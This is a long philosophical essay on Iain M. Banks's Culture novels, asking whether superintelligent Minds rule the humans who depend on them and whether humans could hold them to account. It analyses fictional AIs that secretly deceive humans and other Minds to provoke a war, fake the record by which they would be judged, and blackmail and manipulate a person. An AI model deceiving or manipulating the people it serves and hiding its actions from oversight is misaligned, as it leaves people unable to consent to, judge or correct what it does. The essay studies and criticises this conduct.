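The Culture passes this test on leaving, because nobody needs permission to go. Wolff defines a state as having supreme authority over a territory or a population, and the Culture claims such authority over neither. Wolff also rejects the usual case for majority rule, so he should approve of the minority that broke away after losing the vote on the Idiran War.

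This test identifies only rulers who openly claim a right to be obeyed. Suppose a gang secretly runs a town through bribery and blackmail, behind a mayor who suspects nothing. The gang claims no right to be obeyed, so by this test it doesn't rule the town, though the townspeople would surely disagree once they found out. A power that is hidden well enough can control people without needing their obedience. Wolff could reply that he was asking when people have a duty to obey, and that nobody has a duty to obey a hidden gang. That is true, but the Culture's citizens have reason to worry about hidden power even if they have no duty to obey it.

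### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is concerned with what the powerful could do, regardless of what they claim. In an interview with Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he gives an example from ancient Rome of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does more or less as he likes, but only because the master allows it, so the Romans did not consider him free.

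Pettit calls this condition domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes him as saying that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Arbitrary here means uncontrolled, not unpredictable. A slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side is better off but no freer.

Philosophers who accept this definition disagree about what it takes to control a power. Some say that effective rules are enough if everyone concerned knows them. Others say that the people affected must control the power themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now stop her from drinking, but he doesn't dominate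 her, because he is carrying out her instructions.

The plotters fail on either account. No rule effectively stopped them from luring an enemy into an attack, and the people who would have to live through the war had given them no instructions. By this test, Ishmethit was less free than he probably imagined even before the Affront came, because the plotters could bring armed raiders to his home whenever they thought the cause was good enough.

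A kind Hub does better than the plotters, but the people who depend on it may still not be free. Suppose a Hub has looked after fifty billion people for a thousand years without harming any of them. If it could cut off their transport tomorrow and they couldn't stop it, it has been their master, though a good one. Pettit reminded Mounk that when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, it also declared that it could tax them whenever it wished. The colonists complained even though Parliament had just been kind to them. If residents could enforce the results of the Culture's ballots, the Hub would be in Bob's position, but a machine carries out the results.

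As a rough guide, Pettit says people need enough security to look each other in the eye "without reason for fear or deference". The Culture's humans seem to do this easily, and Gillis describes them as extremely self-confident, even smug. But Pettit asks whether people have reason to be afraid, and they may have reason without knowing it. Ishmethit presumably wasn't afraid of any Mind on the day the *Attitude Adjuster* arrived, though he had reason to be.

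A right to leave helps if there is somewhere tolerable to go. Pettit told Mounk that Thomas Jefferson didn't want industry in North America because factory workers would have nowhere acceptable to move to, so their employers could push them around. People in the Culture are better off than those workers. conscious bob, a reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay, points out that people leave and join the Culture all the time, and that it occasionally splits. Still, someone who leaves on another ship will often find another Mind in charge of it. Genar-Hofoen more or less escapes the Minds by joining the Affront, but few people would find that acceptable.

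Since the eighteenth century, critics have objected that this kind of freedom is only security from interference, which an exceptionally kind master can provide. Pettit replies that making the master a better person isn't enough, because the aim is to make him less of a master. This works for slave-owners, because abolishing slavery takes away their power. But a Mind's power comes from what it is, and would remain even if the Culture abolished all its customs. If being able to overpower someone is enough for domination, then strong people everywhere dominate their frail neighbours. On Earth, the police and courts protect the frail neighbour, but in the Culture only another Mind could protect humans from a Mind, so they would still depend on one.

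The encyclopedia discusses a similar objection about children, who are in their parents' power and mostly benefit from it. It answers that giving children legal rights was still an improvement, because a valuable relationship can contain more unchecked power than it needs. The same could be true of humans and Minds. Even someone who would hate to live without Minds might reasonably want them to have less freedom to start wars.

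### The bootmaker and the academy

Mikhail Bakunin, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary and one of anarchism's founding thinkers, had nothing against experts. In *God and the State*, he writes that he refers to "the authority of the bootmaker" on boots, and consults architects about houses and engineers about railways. He listens to them with respect but lets none of them impose an opinion on him. He asks several, compares their opinions and keeps the right to criticise.

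Bakunin then imagines an academy of the greatest scientists, who make society's laws out of pure love of truth and base them on the latest discoveries. He calls this a monstrosity because science is always incomplete, so the laws would force people to live in ways that don't suit them. People would also be obeying something they revered without understanding, which would make them "a society, not of men, but of brutes". The academicians would eventually become corrupt and keep everyone else stupid so that they would still be needed. He wanted a revolt against what he elsewhere called "the government of science", not against science itself.

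Within a few pages Bakunin seems both to accept authority and to detest it, which has confused many readers. A newer translation of the passage, *What is Authority*, tries to clear up the apparent contradictions, partly by translating one French verb more carefully. His main point is clear enough in the older version. He accepts "all influences of fact, but none of right", meaning people may follow those who know more as long as nobody has an official claim to be followed.

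Like the academy, the plotters know a great deal, mean well and decide for everyone, though they have no official claim to rule. They may be worse, because people can read the academy's laws, but the plot is secret.

Much of the time, a Hub is more like the bootmaker. People can ignore its advice or ask another Mind. They can also judge its work without understanding how it is done, just as someone who could never make a boot can tell when one pinches. An Orbital's residents know whether the transport runs and whether they enjoy their lives. They can't judge the Culture's policy towards the Affront as directly, because the people it hurt or failed to help lived elsewhere. They therefore have to trust a Mind much more when it advises them about other civilisations than when it advises them about travel.

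However, Bakunin also expects people to exchange expertise. "Each directs and is directed in his turn", he writes. The engineer relies on the bootmaker for boots, and the bootmaker relies on the engineer for a bridge. Humans have almost no expertise to offer a Mind, which is also Yudkowsky's complaint. Bakunin thinks that no "universal man", a master of every branch of knowledge, could exist. He argues that if one did, and tried to use his knowledge to impose his authority, society would have to drive him out before he reduced everybody else to slavery and stupidity.

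A Mind comes very close to being this universal man. People would find it hard to drive one out of an Orbital that it keeps running, so in practice they would have to leave. They would soon be asking another Mind for advice unless they could manage without one.

Bakunin's test depends on being able to reject advice, which becomes less realistic as the adviser improves. If a Mind is nearly always right, it would be foolish to ignore it, so it gets its way without imposing anything. The *Fate Amenable To Change* is in this position when other Minds tell it to leave the Excession alone. Bakunin would presumably still call the ship free, since he says he bows to specialists only because his own reason leads him to. But anyone who followed a Mind's advice every day for four centuries would lead much the same life as someone who obeyed its orders.

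His warning about corruption is also less convincing when the experts are Minds. He calls it a law without exception, but he bases it on human academicians. He thinks they grow polite and sluggish once they have a title, whereas the plotting Minds were, if anything, too active.

### Why the tests disagree

| Test of rule | The plotters | A Mind that runs a habitat | Leaving the Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
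| Wolff: does it claim a right to be obeyed? | Not rulers, because they deceive people and claim no right to command them | Not a ruler, though residents who never question it give up their own judgment | Nobody has a duty to stay |
| Pettit: could it interfere without those affected controlling it? | They dominate everyone they can push into a war | It dominates the residents, however kind it is, unless they can control it | Helps people who can find an acceptable life elsewhere, less so if another Mind runs it |
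| Bakunin: do people follow it freely, and could they refuse? | They impose their judgment, like the academy | Like the bootmaker while residents can compare and refuse its advice | A real way to refuse, unless people go straight to another Mind |

These answers differ because Wolff looks at what the powerful claim, Pettit at what they could do, and Bakunin at how other people come to follow them. The answers would mostly agree about an old-fashioned monarchy, where the king claimed obedience, could enforce it and didn't encourage his subjects to seek other advice. The Minds have more power than any king but don't claim obedience, and people generally follow them because doing so works out well.

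The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties. With this distinction, one can agree with both Wolff and Pettit. The Culture may have no state, and therefore nobody with a right to command, but its Minds may still dominate people, much as a landowner can dominate tenants. Banks would then be right to call the Culture an anarchy, but this would be less reassuring about the Minds' power than he intended.

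Pettit's test is the most useful for judging dependence because it turns on what could happen to people if the Minds' goodwill ran out. But by that test, the kindest Hub in the Culture is guilty of the same thing as the plotters. Bakunin's view of authority can distinguish them. A Hub that answers questions and runs the transport leaves its residents free to ignore it, at least in most matters, whereas the plotters made a choice for thirty trillion people and hid it from them. People's dependence on the Minds isn't enough to make the Minds rulers, but it did allow a few of them to act like rulers without asking anyone.

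### Whether humans could hold a Mind to account

Officials have to use some discretion, however good the rules are. Pettit and others who share his view therefore want them to give public reasons for their decisions, and want everyone to have an equal chance to object and an impartial body to hear the objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means an agency can't just announce a decision and cite its expertise. But public reasons are useful only if the public can judge them.

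Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what happens when it can't. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, writes about a possible future superintelligence with a limited role in government, but the problem is much the same in the Culture. Rost argues that accountability requires overseers to be able to see what an official is doing, make the official justify it, and penalise the official if it goes badly.

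With a central bank, one part can make up for another. Legislators may find the bank's reasoning obscure, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders with the help of their own economists, and eventually replace them. Rost argues that this stops working when the official is far cleverer than all its overseers. All three parts then weaken together, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the official's performance.

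Rost also distinguishes between reasoning that people can't see and reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that an offender would reoffend, is an example of the first. It was a fairly simple statistical model, but its developer kept the workings a trade secret.

The plot in *Excession* was hidden in the same way. Readers can follow it and form an opinion without being as clever as a Mind, and the Culture's citizens could have done the same if somebody had published the plotters' messages in time.

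The plan is easy to follow partly because a human made it up. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay remarked that Banks had only a human brain to run his superintelligences on. Minds as clever as Banks says they are would presumably have some plans that no human could follow and no novelist could write down. Even this plot has parts that humans would struggle to check, such as a forecast of how many would die in the war and how many would suffer if the Affront carried on as before. People would have to take a Mind's word for the numbers, or choose between Minds that disagreed.

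People could instead ignore the Minds' reasoning and judge the results. Rost takes this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to understand how it reaches its decisions, but they do need a reliable view of its record. An Orbital's residents have such a view of most of what their Hub does. The plot was different because people would judge the war by who had started it, and the plotters were faking that part of the record. This closely fits Rost's warning that a much cleverer agent can shape the measures people use to judge it.

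Rost's argument has limits when applied to the Culture. It assumes a single superior agent, and Rost says that several agents checking each other would change the analysis. The Culture has a vast number of Minds, any of which could follow the plotters' reasoning. The argument may also be circular, as Rost admits. Its standards come from democratic theories in which people are expected to understand those who govern them, so a being beyond their understanding seems certain to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results by the same standards. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish a good central bank from a bad sentencing program, but not that anything much cleverer than humans could meet them.

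Humans in the Culture could probably still hold a Mind to account for much of what it does if other Minds helped them, as economists help legislators. They would be relying on one Mind to judge another, but people who can't follow two experts' arguments can still notice that the experts disagree and ask why. In *Excession* the humans never get the chance, because even the Minds who suspect their colleagues keep their suspicions among themselves.

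## Whether good ends can justify a war started in secret

The best defence of the plot is that the Affront's victims had even less say than the Culture's humans, and suffered far more. If ending that suffering required deceiving thirty trillion comfortable people, those people might have little to complain about. Saying that lying is wrong isn't enough to answer this defence.

### The plotters' reasoning

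Nobody in *Excession* sets out the whole argument, but the plot and the *Attitude Adjuster*'s private thoughts suggest something like this:

1. The Affront cause suffering on a vast scale, and they cause more of it every day.
2. The Culture has tried peaceful influence for centuries, with little result.
3. The Culture could defeat the Affront in a war and then put a stop to their cruelty.
4. The Culture will not start such a war unprovoked, but it will fight if the Affront attack.
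5. The war would do less harm than leaving the Affront alone.
6. So somebody ought to arrange an attack.

The strongest point in the plot's favour is that the Culture loses almost nothing by waiting, while the Affront's females and prey animals suffer through every year of delay. The people who recommend another century of diplomacy live for about four centuries and can switch off pain, and the Affront's victims can do neither.

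The Affront also have little right to complain. Nobody forced them to kill the keeper and steal the warships, and they did both happily. The plotters even tried to keep the war small by choosing old ships, putting one of their own in command and counting on a much larger fleet in reserve. If someone in the nineteenth century could have tricked slave-owners into a war they were certain to lose within weeks, many decent people would at least have been tempted to try it.

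The fourth step is weaker than it looks. The Culture decided against fighting the Affront soon after its terrible war with the Idirans. By the time of the plot, that decision was roughly four centuries old, about as long as a human in the Culture lives, so most of the humans alive when it was made had died. Banks says that the Culture's people learn throughout their lives that others, no less worthy than themselves, are still suffering elsewhere. They might have voted for a war to help the Affront's victims. Anyone could have proposed a ballot on it, but the plotters, who knew that the Culture had refused once, did not propose one.

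The third step also has a gap, because defeating the Affront's fleet would not by itself change how they live. The Culture would still have to occupy the Affront's territory, protect their subjects from them and undo what they had done to their own females. The Padressahl spent centuries trying to teach the Affront better morals, and the Affront might learn even more slowly after being conquered.

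### How much depends on the war staying small

The fifth step depends on a forecast, and an example with invented figures shows how easily the forecast can change the verdict. Suppose the Affront end or ruin ten million lives a year, and peaceful influence would take another two hundred years to stop them. Waiting then costs two billion lives. A short war would cost a hundred million lives and end the cruelty at once, but a war that spread to other civilisations would cost twenty billion. If *p* is the chance that the war spreads, its expected cost in billions of lives is:

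0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 0.1 + 19.9*p*

The war does less harm than waiting if this is less than two billion, that is, if *p* is below about 9.5 per cent.

| Chance that the war spreads | Expected cost of the war | Cost of waiting | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.30 billion lives | 2 billion lives | War |
| 5 per cent | 1.10 billion lives | 2 billion lives | War |
| 10 per cent | 2.09 billion lives | 2 billion lives | Waiting, but only just |
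| 20 per cent | 4.08 billion lives | 2 billion lives | Waiting |

The other guesses matter too. If peaceful influence needed only fifty more years, half a billion people would die while the Culture waited, and the war would be justified only if its chance of spreading were below about 2 per cent. Two people who agree about how wicked the Affront are could therefore still disagree about the war because their estimates of that chance differ by a few percentage points.

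The plotters had good reason to think that the Affront would lose quickly. But they arranged for the fighting to converge on the Excession, which came close to destroying the *Sleeper Service*. No Mind understood the Excession, so nobody could have reliably estimated how likely it was to do one thing or another. The fighting did end quickly, but that doesn't show that the plan was safe.

Secrecy makes it more likely that a bad forecast will lead to war. If ten groups of Minds each considered the same plan in private and honestly estimated the risk, nine might decide against it, but the tenth, the most optimistic, would start the war anyway. If the groups had talked to each other, the nine could have pointed out what the tenth had missed.

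### Proving that interference works

Banks expected the Culture to make calculations of this kind. He told Roberts that it had to prove its interference was generally right, and that the justification always had "something to do with statistics". Roberts later asked whether the Chelgrian civil war, which the Culture had accidentally caused, meant that this approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks thought it only proved that nobody gets it right every time, even with good statistics and good intentions. The Culture admits the mistake, adds the lesson to its statistics, and is more cautious in later interventions.

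This is a sensible defence of interfering in general, but it does little to justify the plot. A good record of helping other societies with advisers and spies is weak evidence that a few Minds will succeed with the untested method of tricking a society into an attack.

The plot would also have distorted the statistics the Culture uses to judge its interventions. If it had stayed secret, the records would have shown that the Affront attacked without provocation after centuries of patient diplomacy. Banks's method of judging interventions by their record requires the Culture to admit what it did, which would have defeated the plotters' plan. Minds that studied the false record later would have concluded that it is better to strike early against people like the Affront because patience fails with them, and they would have used that lesson to decide what to do about the next cruel society.

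### The vote on the Idiran War

Unlike the war plotted in *Excession*, the earlier Idiran War went to a vote of the Culture's ships and habitats. The minority that opposed it, known as the Peace faction, split off just before the fighting started.

Many of the faction's members never came back. Banks writes that they preferred to stay outside as long as the majority refused to renounce the future use of force, and that the faction still includes millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole solar systems. Two hundred Orbitals would hold a trillion people even if they were nine-tenths empty, so renouncing force evidently mattered to a great many people.

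The vote gave opponents of the Idiran War a chance to argue against it, and then to leave the Culture before anyone killed in their name. It didn't make the war a good one. A fair procedure can produce a terrible decision, and the war killed billions.

The plot denied people who might have voted against war with the Affront a fair chance to argue against it or stay out of it. Individuals have the most influence during the debate before a vote, but the plotters made sure that any debate would begin after an attack, when it is much harder to argue for peace. Pacifists could still have declared themselves neutral, but they would have decided based on false information, and a war that had already started might have reached them anyway.

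The plotters wanted to use people's willingness to fight in self-defence to get a war of conquest meant to improve a foreign society, which those people might not have supported. The plot also wronged citizens who would have voted for such a war. Even those who longed to free the Affront's victims lost the chance to say so openly and persuade others, so they would have had no part in bringing about the war they wanted.

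Banks complained that planned economies on Earth lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of the mass of citizens. He wanted citizens to help design the plans as well as choose the goals, which suggests that he would have objected to a war started in secret. He was writing about economics, and a covert operation can hardly consult thirty trillion people. Still, it would be odd to insist that citizens help decide what their society produces but not whom it fights.

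His objection to markets also fits the plotters fairly well. He says a market might be morally acceptable if no conscious creature could be treated purely as a resource. The plotters used the sleeping warships as bait, although most of those ships had Minds, and treated the hermit who looked after them as an acceptable loss.

### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states could stop going to war. He argues that an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle the person acts on, could not be made public. If a person has to hide their maxim because everyone would oppose it if they knew it, Kant thinks the only explanation is that it threatens everyone with injustice.

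One of his examples is a state that fears a growing neighbour and wants to attack first. If it announced this policy, the neighbour would strike sooner, so announcing the policy would defeat it. Another is a large state that wants to annex a smaller one that divides its territory. If it said so, small states would quickly unite against it.

The test applies to principles rather than details, which matters because many honest activities need some secrecy. The police can announce that they sometimes leave decoy cars on the street, and the policy still works because thieves can't tell which cars are decoys. The plotters might try the same defence. The Culture could announce that some of its badly guarded warships were bait, and the Affront might be greedy enough to take the risk.

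But the plotters also had to deceive their own side. Their principle was roughly that a few Minds may provoke an attack on the Culture whenever they privately think a war would do good. If they had published this principle, the rest of the Culture would have investigated the theft at Pittance before treating it as an act of aggression, and the plotters would have lost their pretext for war. The principle also threatens everyone, including people who would welcome this war, because the next group of Minds might use it against a different enemy.

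The plot therefore fails Kant's test. Kant says the test also rules out rebellion against a tyrant, because rebels have to hide their plans. He admits that a tyrant who is overthrown suffers no injustice, but he still condemns the rebels. Yet if the Affront's subjects had secretly planned an uprising, hardly anyone today would call it unjust because it was secret. Failing the test is a good reason for suspicion, but perhaps not proof of injustice. The failure counts more heavily against the plotters than against the rebels, because the plotters hid their plan from the people they meant to send to war.

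Passing Kant's publicity test proves even less than failing it. Kant points out that someone with decidedly superior power doesn't need to hide their plans. The Culture is so much stronger than the Affront that it could have announced an invasion a year ahead and still won, but the invasion might still have been unjust.

He also describes policies that can succeed only if people know about them, and thinks they agree with both justice and politics. An ultimatum is a good example. The Culture could have publicly told the Affront to stop torturing their subjects or face a ballot on war. The threat could work only if the Affront heard it, and the Culture's citizens would have known what their side was doing. If the Affront had ignored it, the citizens could have decided what to do next.

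The plotters had excellent intentions, but Kant also argues that good intentions aren't enough. He treats both kindness and respect for people's rights as duties, but only respect for rights is unconditional. He says that anyone who wants to enjoy feeling benevolent should first make sure they haven't violated anybody's rights. He complains that politicians like to reduce every duty to kindness, because this leaves them free to decide what is good for other people.

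### When secrecy makes an act right

Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, can't rule out secret plots so easily. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick expects a utilitarian to follow ordinary morality most of the time. But in a passage that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints, he allows that an act may be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. He then draws the strange conclusion that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

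Sidgwick is considering exceptions to moral rules that only some people could safely use. They may apply to a class of people with "exceptional qualities of intellect, temperament, or character". A society of enlightened utilitarians would accept such exceptions, but in a less enlightened one, announcing them might do more harm by weakening everyone's morals than good by improving them. The doctrine is convenient for the plotters because Minds, with their exceptional intellects, could easily claim to belong to this class.

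The plotters would struggle to meet Sidgwick's conditions, which in the most extreme cases include a reasonable expectation of perfect secrecy. They were hiding from other Minds just as clever as they were, and their plan needed the *Sleeper Service*, which had not agreed to it. They must also have expected the secret to last after the war, when thousands of Affronters could compare what they remembered. They may have thought their chances were good, but they could not realistically have expected perfect secrecy.

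The English philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the doctrine as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick against him, give their own account of his objection in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), also published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013). They picture white administrators in cane chairs, discussing how best to govern the local people. The administrators consult each other and the government at home, but never the people they govern, so nobody corrects their mistakes. The administrators also find it easy to believe that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

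This description mostly fits the Minds' private messages. The plotters consulted neither the Culture's citizens nor the Affront's victims. The victims presumably wanted to be free, but they might have had views about a war fought where they lived. The charge of self-interest fits less well, because the plotters had nothing obvious to gain from conquering the Affront. They may have enjoyed feeling righteous, though, which can also affect judgment.

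De Lazari-Radek and Singer think Sidgwick was right all the same, and they defend him with a hard case. In their example, a surgeon is about to operate on the brain of a patient whose organs could save four others. If she lets him die on the table, nobody will suspect her. They accept that killing him would be right if she could be certain of perfect secrecy and of the result. But they add that nobody should recommend it, even privately, because real doctors never have that certainty and patients need to trust their doctors.

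The plotters were much more like a real doctor than the imaginary surgeon, who needs no accomplices and whose plan is certain to work because the example stipulates it. The plotters needed the Affront to take the bait, hundreds of warships to believe a lie, and the cooperation of the *Sleeper Service*, which did not cooperate. Readers can accept everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about the surgeon and still reject the plot.

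They also expect anyone who acts in secret to ask whether they would let somebody else do the same in similar circumstances. The plotters would have to accept that other, equally well-meaning Minds might be tricking *them* into a war at that moment. Perhaps they would, but even the *Attitude Adjuster* felt guilty about tricking the stolen ships.

Although de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend secrecy in principle, they give five reasons for avoiding it in most cases. One concerns how children learn morality, but the other four apply to the Minds. People need a shared code so that they can trust each other, and the plot left several Minds unsure which colleagues they could safely warn. Open discussion catches mistakes. Elites who exempt themselves from the rules start to feel superior and find excuses for their privileges. Most people also prefer not to be deceived, and if it is good for people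 to get what they prefer, deception harms them even if they never find out. By that standard, the plotters would have wronged trillions of people even if their plan had worked perfectly.

The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines a million people who can follow only very simple rules, and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thinks the genius should keep to the same rules as everyone else, except to prevent a disaster. A Mind among humans is in a similar position. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that preventing a disaster may itself require deceit, so Hooker's exception permits secrecy after all. The Affront's empire surely counts as a disaster, so Hooker couldn't condemn the plotters merely for lying. But they would have to show that no honest method would have worked, and they hadn't tried a ballot or an ultimatum.

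In his reply, *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the strong case for openness in most circumstances. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than they seem to.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention mental reservation, an old device of Catholic moral theology that would have suited the plotters. A nurse may tell a feverish patient that his temperature is normal today, silently adding "for someone as ill as you are". After Pittance, a plotter could have truthfully announced that the Affront had attacked the Culture, silently adding that the plotters had invited the attack. Kant lists mental reservation among the dishonest habits of politicians.

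People can lose trust in someone once they learn that he approves of deception for good ends. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a debate in which Singer asked people to give about a tenth of their income to charity, far less than he had once seemed to demand. After reading the paper on secrecy, Caplan was almost certain that Singer was only pretending to be moderate because moderation raises more money. Caplan may be wrong, but it is hard to see what Singer could say to convince him, since a sincere denial and a useful lie would sound the same. The Interesting Times Gang would have the same problem after the plot, and people might not believe its next warning even if the attack were real.

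Singer has made his doctrine public. When the podcaster Joe Walker asked him about the paper, in an interview that *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* reprints in part, Singer said it had grown into a book chapter and invited listeners to order the book.

### Whose war it was to start

Arguments about the plot often fail to separate whether the war would have been good for the Affront's victims from whether the plotters were entitled to start it. The anarchist William Gillis shrugs off the Culture's conspiracies because he trusts it to do more good than harm, but that doesn't address whether the plotters had the right to start a war. Someone who condemns them as liars does address that right, but hasn't shown that the victims would be better off without a war.

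The answers can differ. If a bank clerk steals his customers' savings and gives them to famine relief, he may save hundreds of lives, but the customers can still say that the money wasn't his to give. Conversely, a society could vote fairly for a war that only made the people it was meant to help more miserable.

The war might well have been good for the victims. They would probably have gained a great deal if it had stayed short and the Culture had then done the slow work of protecting them, but they might have gained nothing if it had spread or if the Culture had won and gone home.

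The plotters' right to start the war is much harder to defend. In his essay, Banks mentions people who get hold of a starship and try to set themselves up as God or Emperor on some backward planet. Contact follows them and does whatever it thinks necessary to stop them from hurting anyone. The plotters had far better motives than these people, but they also acted without the Culture's permission.

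People may sometimes act without permission when there is no time to ask for it. For example, a passer-by may break a window to rescue a child from a burning house. The Excession gave the plotters only a brief opportunity, but the Affront had been cruel for centuries, and in that time the plotters could have put their case to the people who would have to fight.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may say that if the war did the most good, starting it was right and nobody needed to grant permission. But they also judge praise and blame by their results, as both Hooker and de Lazari-Radek and Singer point out. Someone who thought the plot was right could therefore still want the other Minds to expose and condemn it, because the next group to try the same thing might be wrong about its enemy.

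## Whether the Culture can check and correct its Minds

After the war, the other Minds could treat the plotters as criminals or as colleagues who had botched an ordinary job. Their choice matters to the dispute because any society will have members who abuse its trust, and even a society without rulers has to deal with them.

### Breach or business as usual

The plot may have been a breach that the Culture's informal checks caught. Nobody had authorised it, several Minds grew suspicious of their own accord, and the ship the plotters most needed turned against them. Alternatively, Minds may normally make large decisions in secret, as the plotters did, and this plot may be unusual only because the reader sees it fail.

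If the plot was a breach of the Culture's norms, we would expect the Minds that uncovered it to have told everyone, humans included, since they had nothing to hide. We would also expect the plotters to be punished even if they had succeeded, and similar schemes to be rare. If the plot was normal practice, we would expect the Minds to have kept the news to themselves, any punishment to have been light or for failing rather than for plotting, and other Minds to have continued similar schemes.

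### What became of the plotters

TV Tropes says that the conspiracy "is apparently punished, having failed in their efforts". The entry mentions no judge, hearing or penalty, and it is weak evidence because fans wrote it. The *Attitude Adjuster* was already dead by then, after a confrontation with the *Killing Time*, not a trial.

The entry doesn't mention anyone telling the citizens, either. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Excession* finds few signs of lasting repercussions, although Culture warships had fired on each other in what the reviewer calls technically a civil war. The reviewer thinks a human empire would have torn itself apart afterwards, and attributes the calm to how Minds work. It is also possible that hardly anyone knew. Citizens may have heard about a short war with the Affront, but neither account suggests they learned who had arranged it.

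The evidence on disclosure only slightly favours business as usual, because a novel about Minds could easily leave out a public announcement, just as it leaves out most of public life.

If the plotters were punished, that suggests the Culture can correct its Minds. But a spy agency may sack the people who planned a failed coup and then plan another, so it would help to know whether the other Minds objected to the plot itself or only to its failure.

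The Culture's treatment of the Affront is better evidence. According to TV Tropes, the Culture lets them carry on in their present state. Yet the raid on Pittance had given the Culture all the justification it needed for a war of conquest, which the Affront had no hope of winning. If most Minds had privately favoured the plotters' policy, they could have condemned the deception and still used the raid as an excuse for war. They didn't, which suggests that they did not want the war, or not on those terms.

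This correction did not help the Affront's victims, because the Culture undid the plot by returning to the policy that had already failed to protect them for centuries.

### Redesign, a smaller job or exile

In his essay, Banks admits that the way the Culture makes its artificial intelligences leaves a small number of them with personality problems. These machines can choose between cooperative redesign, a more limited role in the Culture and constrained exile. Just before this, he explains that humans who go into exile in search of power lose access to the Culture's technology, and that Contact makes sure they don't arrive among less advanced people with too great an advantage.

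The Culture is similarly mild with difficult humans. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks’ Culture Novels* says the Culture mostly moves troublemakers into positions where they can do the least damage. A few end up working for Special Circumstances, though this seems an odd way to limit the damage they can do.

Each of the three options would be hard to apply to the plotters. Redesign is meant for a faulty machine, but the plotters' hatred of cruelty is exactly what the Culture tries to teach. Fetlińska describes a passage in *Look to Windward* about civilisations that tried to build artificial intelligences with none of their makers' values. These "perfect" machines sublimed almost immediately, as the Padressahl did. A Mind that stays and cares about anyone has inherited that concern from somebody, so removing the plotters' urge to rescue strangers might leave them with no interest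 in people at all. A smaller change, such as a stronger reluctance to lie, might work, but the redesign is cooperative, so the plotters would have to agree that they needed it.

Limiting a Mind's role is the most practical of the three options. Nobody appointed the Interesting Times Gang, so nobody can formally expel a member, but the others can stop answering its messages. The Culture also enforces manners among humans by shunning offenders.

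Exile would be much harder, because a Mind is itself the Culture's most advanced technology and can't leave that technology behind. The other Minds would have to take away its ship or keep watch on it. They did watch the *Sleeper Service* after it turned Eccentric, using an escort that TV Tropes calls an "official/unofficial stalker". The escort was the nearest thing the Culture had to a slap-drone for ships, but it failed to notice the war fleet, and when the *Sleeper Service* wanted to leave, it outran the escort.

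Banks doesn't say who offers an errant machine these choices, or what happens if it refuses them all. Presumably other Minds would then have to use force.

### The ship that nobody stops

The *Grey Area*, a ship that reads people's minds to find war criminals, shows how the Culture deals with a Mind that openly misbehaves. According to TV Tropes, the ship makes a retired soldier who took part in a genocide live through the agonising deaths of his victims, one after another. After what feels like days, he wakes in his bedroom to find that only seconds have passed, and then it starts again, over and over until his hearts give out.

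Other Minds are disgusted that the *Grey Area* reads people's minds. They can read or alter a human brain so easily that they regard doing it as taking advantage, and they compare it to bestiality. They call the ship "Meatfucker", and some argue that it should no longer count as part of the Culture, but none of them try to stop it.

The taboo itself seems strong, though. According to TV Tropes, the *Grey Area* is notorious as the only Mind that manipulates organic brains directly. Almost all of the Culture's many Minds obey a rule that nobody enforces and that protects beings who could never defend themselves. This is some evidence that manners can restrain a superintelligence.

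Manners can restrain a Mind only if it cares what others think. The *Grey Area* accepts being an outcast, so the other Minds' contempt has no effect on it. The plotters did care about their reputation among the other Minds, but they protected it by hiding what they were doing.

### How Special Circumstances used Gurgeh

If such plots are normal in the Culture, the other novels should contain similar ones, and *The Player of Games* clearly does. The drone Mawhrin-Skel, which claims that Special Circumstances rejected it for its violent temperament, tempts the game player Gurgeh to cheat in a match. It then threatens to expose him unless he helps it get its old job back. Soon afterwards, Contact offers him a long journey to the Empire of Azad, and he accepts largely because of the blackmail.

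On the last page, the narrator reveals that it is Mawhrin-Skel, which had worked for Special Circumstances all along and had travelled with Gurgeh under another name. Special Circumstances had created Gurgeh's problem so that he would accept its solution. After the emperor's death, the drone tells Gurgeh that the Culture used him to bring the empire down, but it reveals its own part in the blackmail only to the reader.

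Lawyers, Guns & Money calls Gurgeh an instrument of Special Circumstances, but points out that on the trip he rediscovers kindness, cooperation and mercy, which he had come to despise. The experience may well have been good for him, as it could be for many people who are tricked for their own good, but that doesn't mean he had a choice.

A line in *Excession* suggests that somebody later reviewed an operation against Azad. The line, as quoted by TV Tropes, mentions a "post-debacle steering committee report following the Azadian matter", which apparently dealt with emergencies and "allowed subterfuges". TV Tropes takes this to mean new rules made after Gurgeh's visit, but the usual chronology of the series puts his visit about two centuries after *Excession*. Banks may have had an earlier quarrel with the empire in mind, or may have lost track of the dates.

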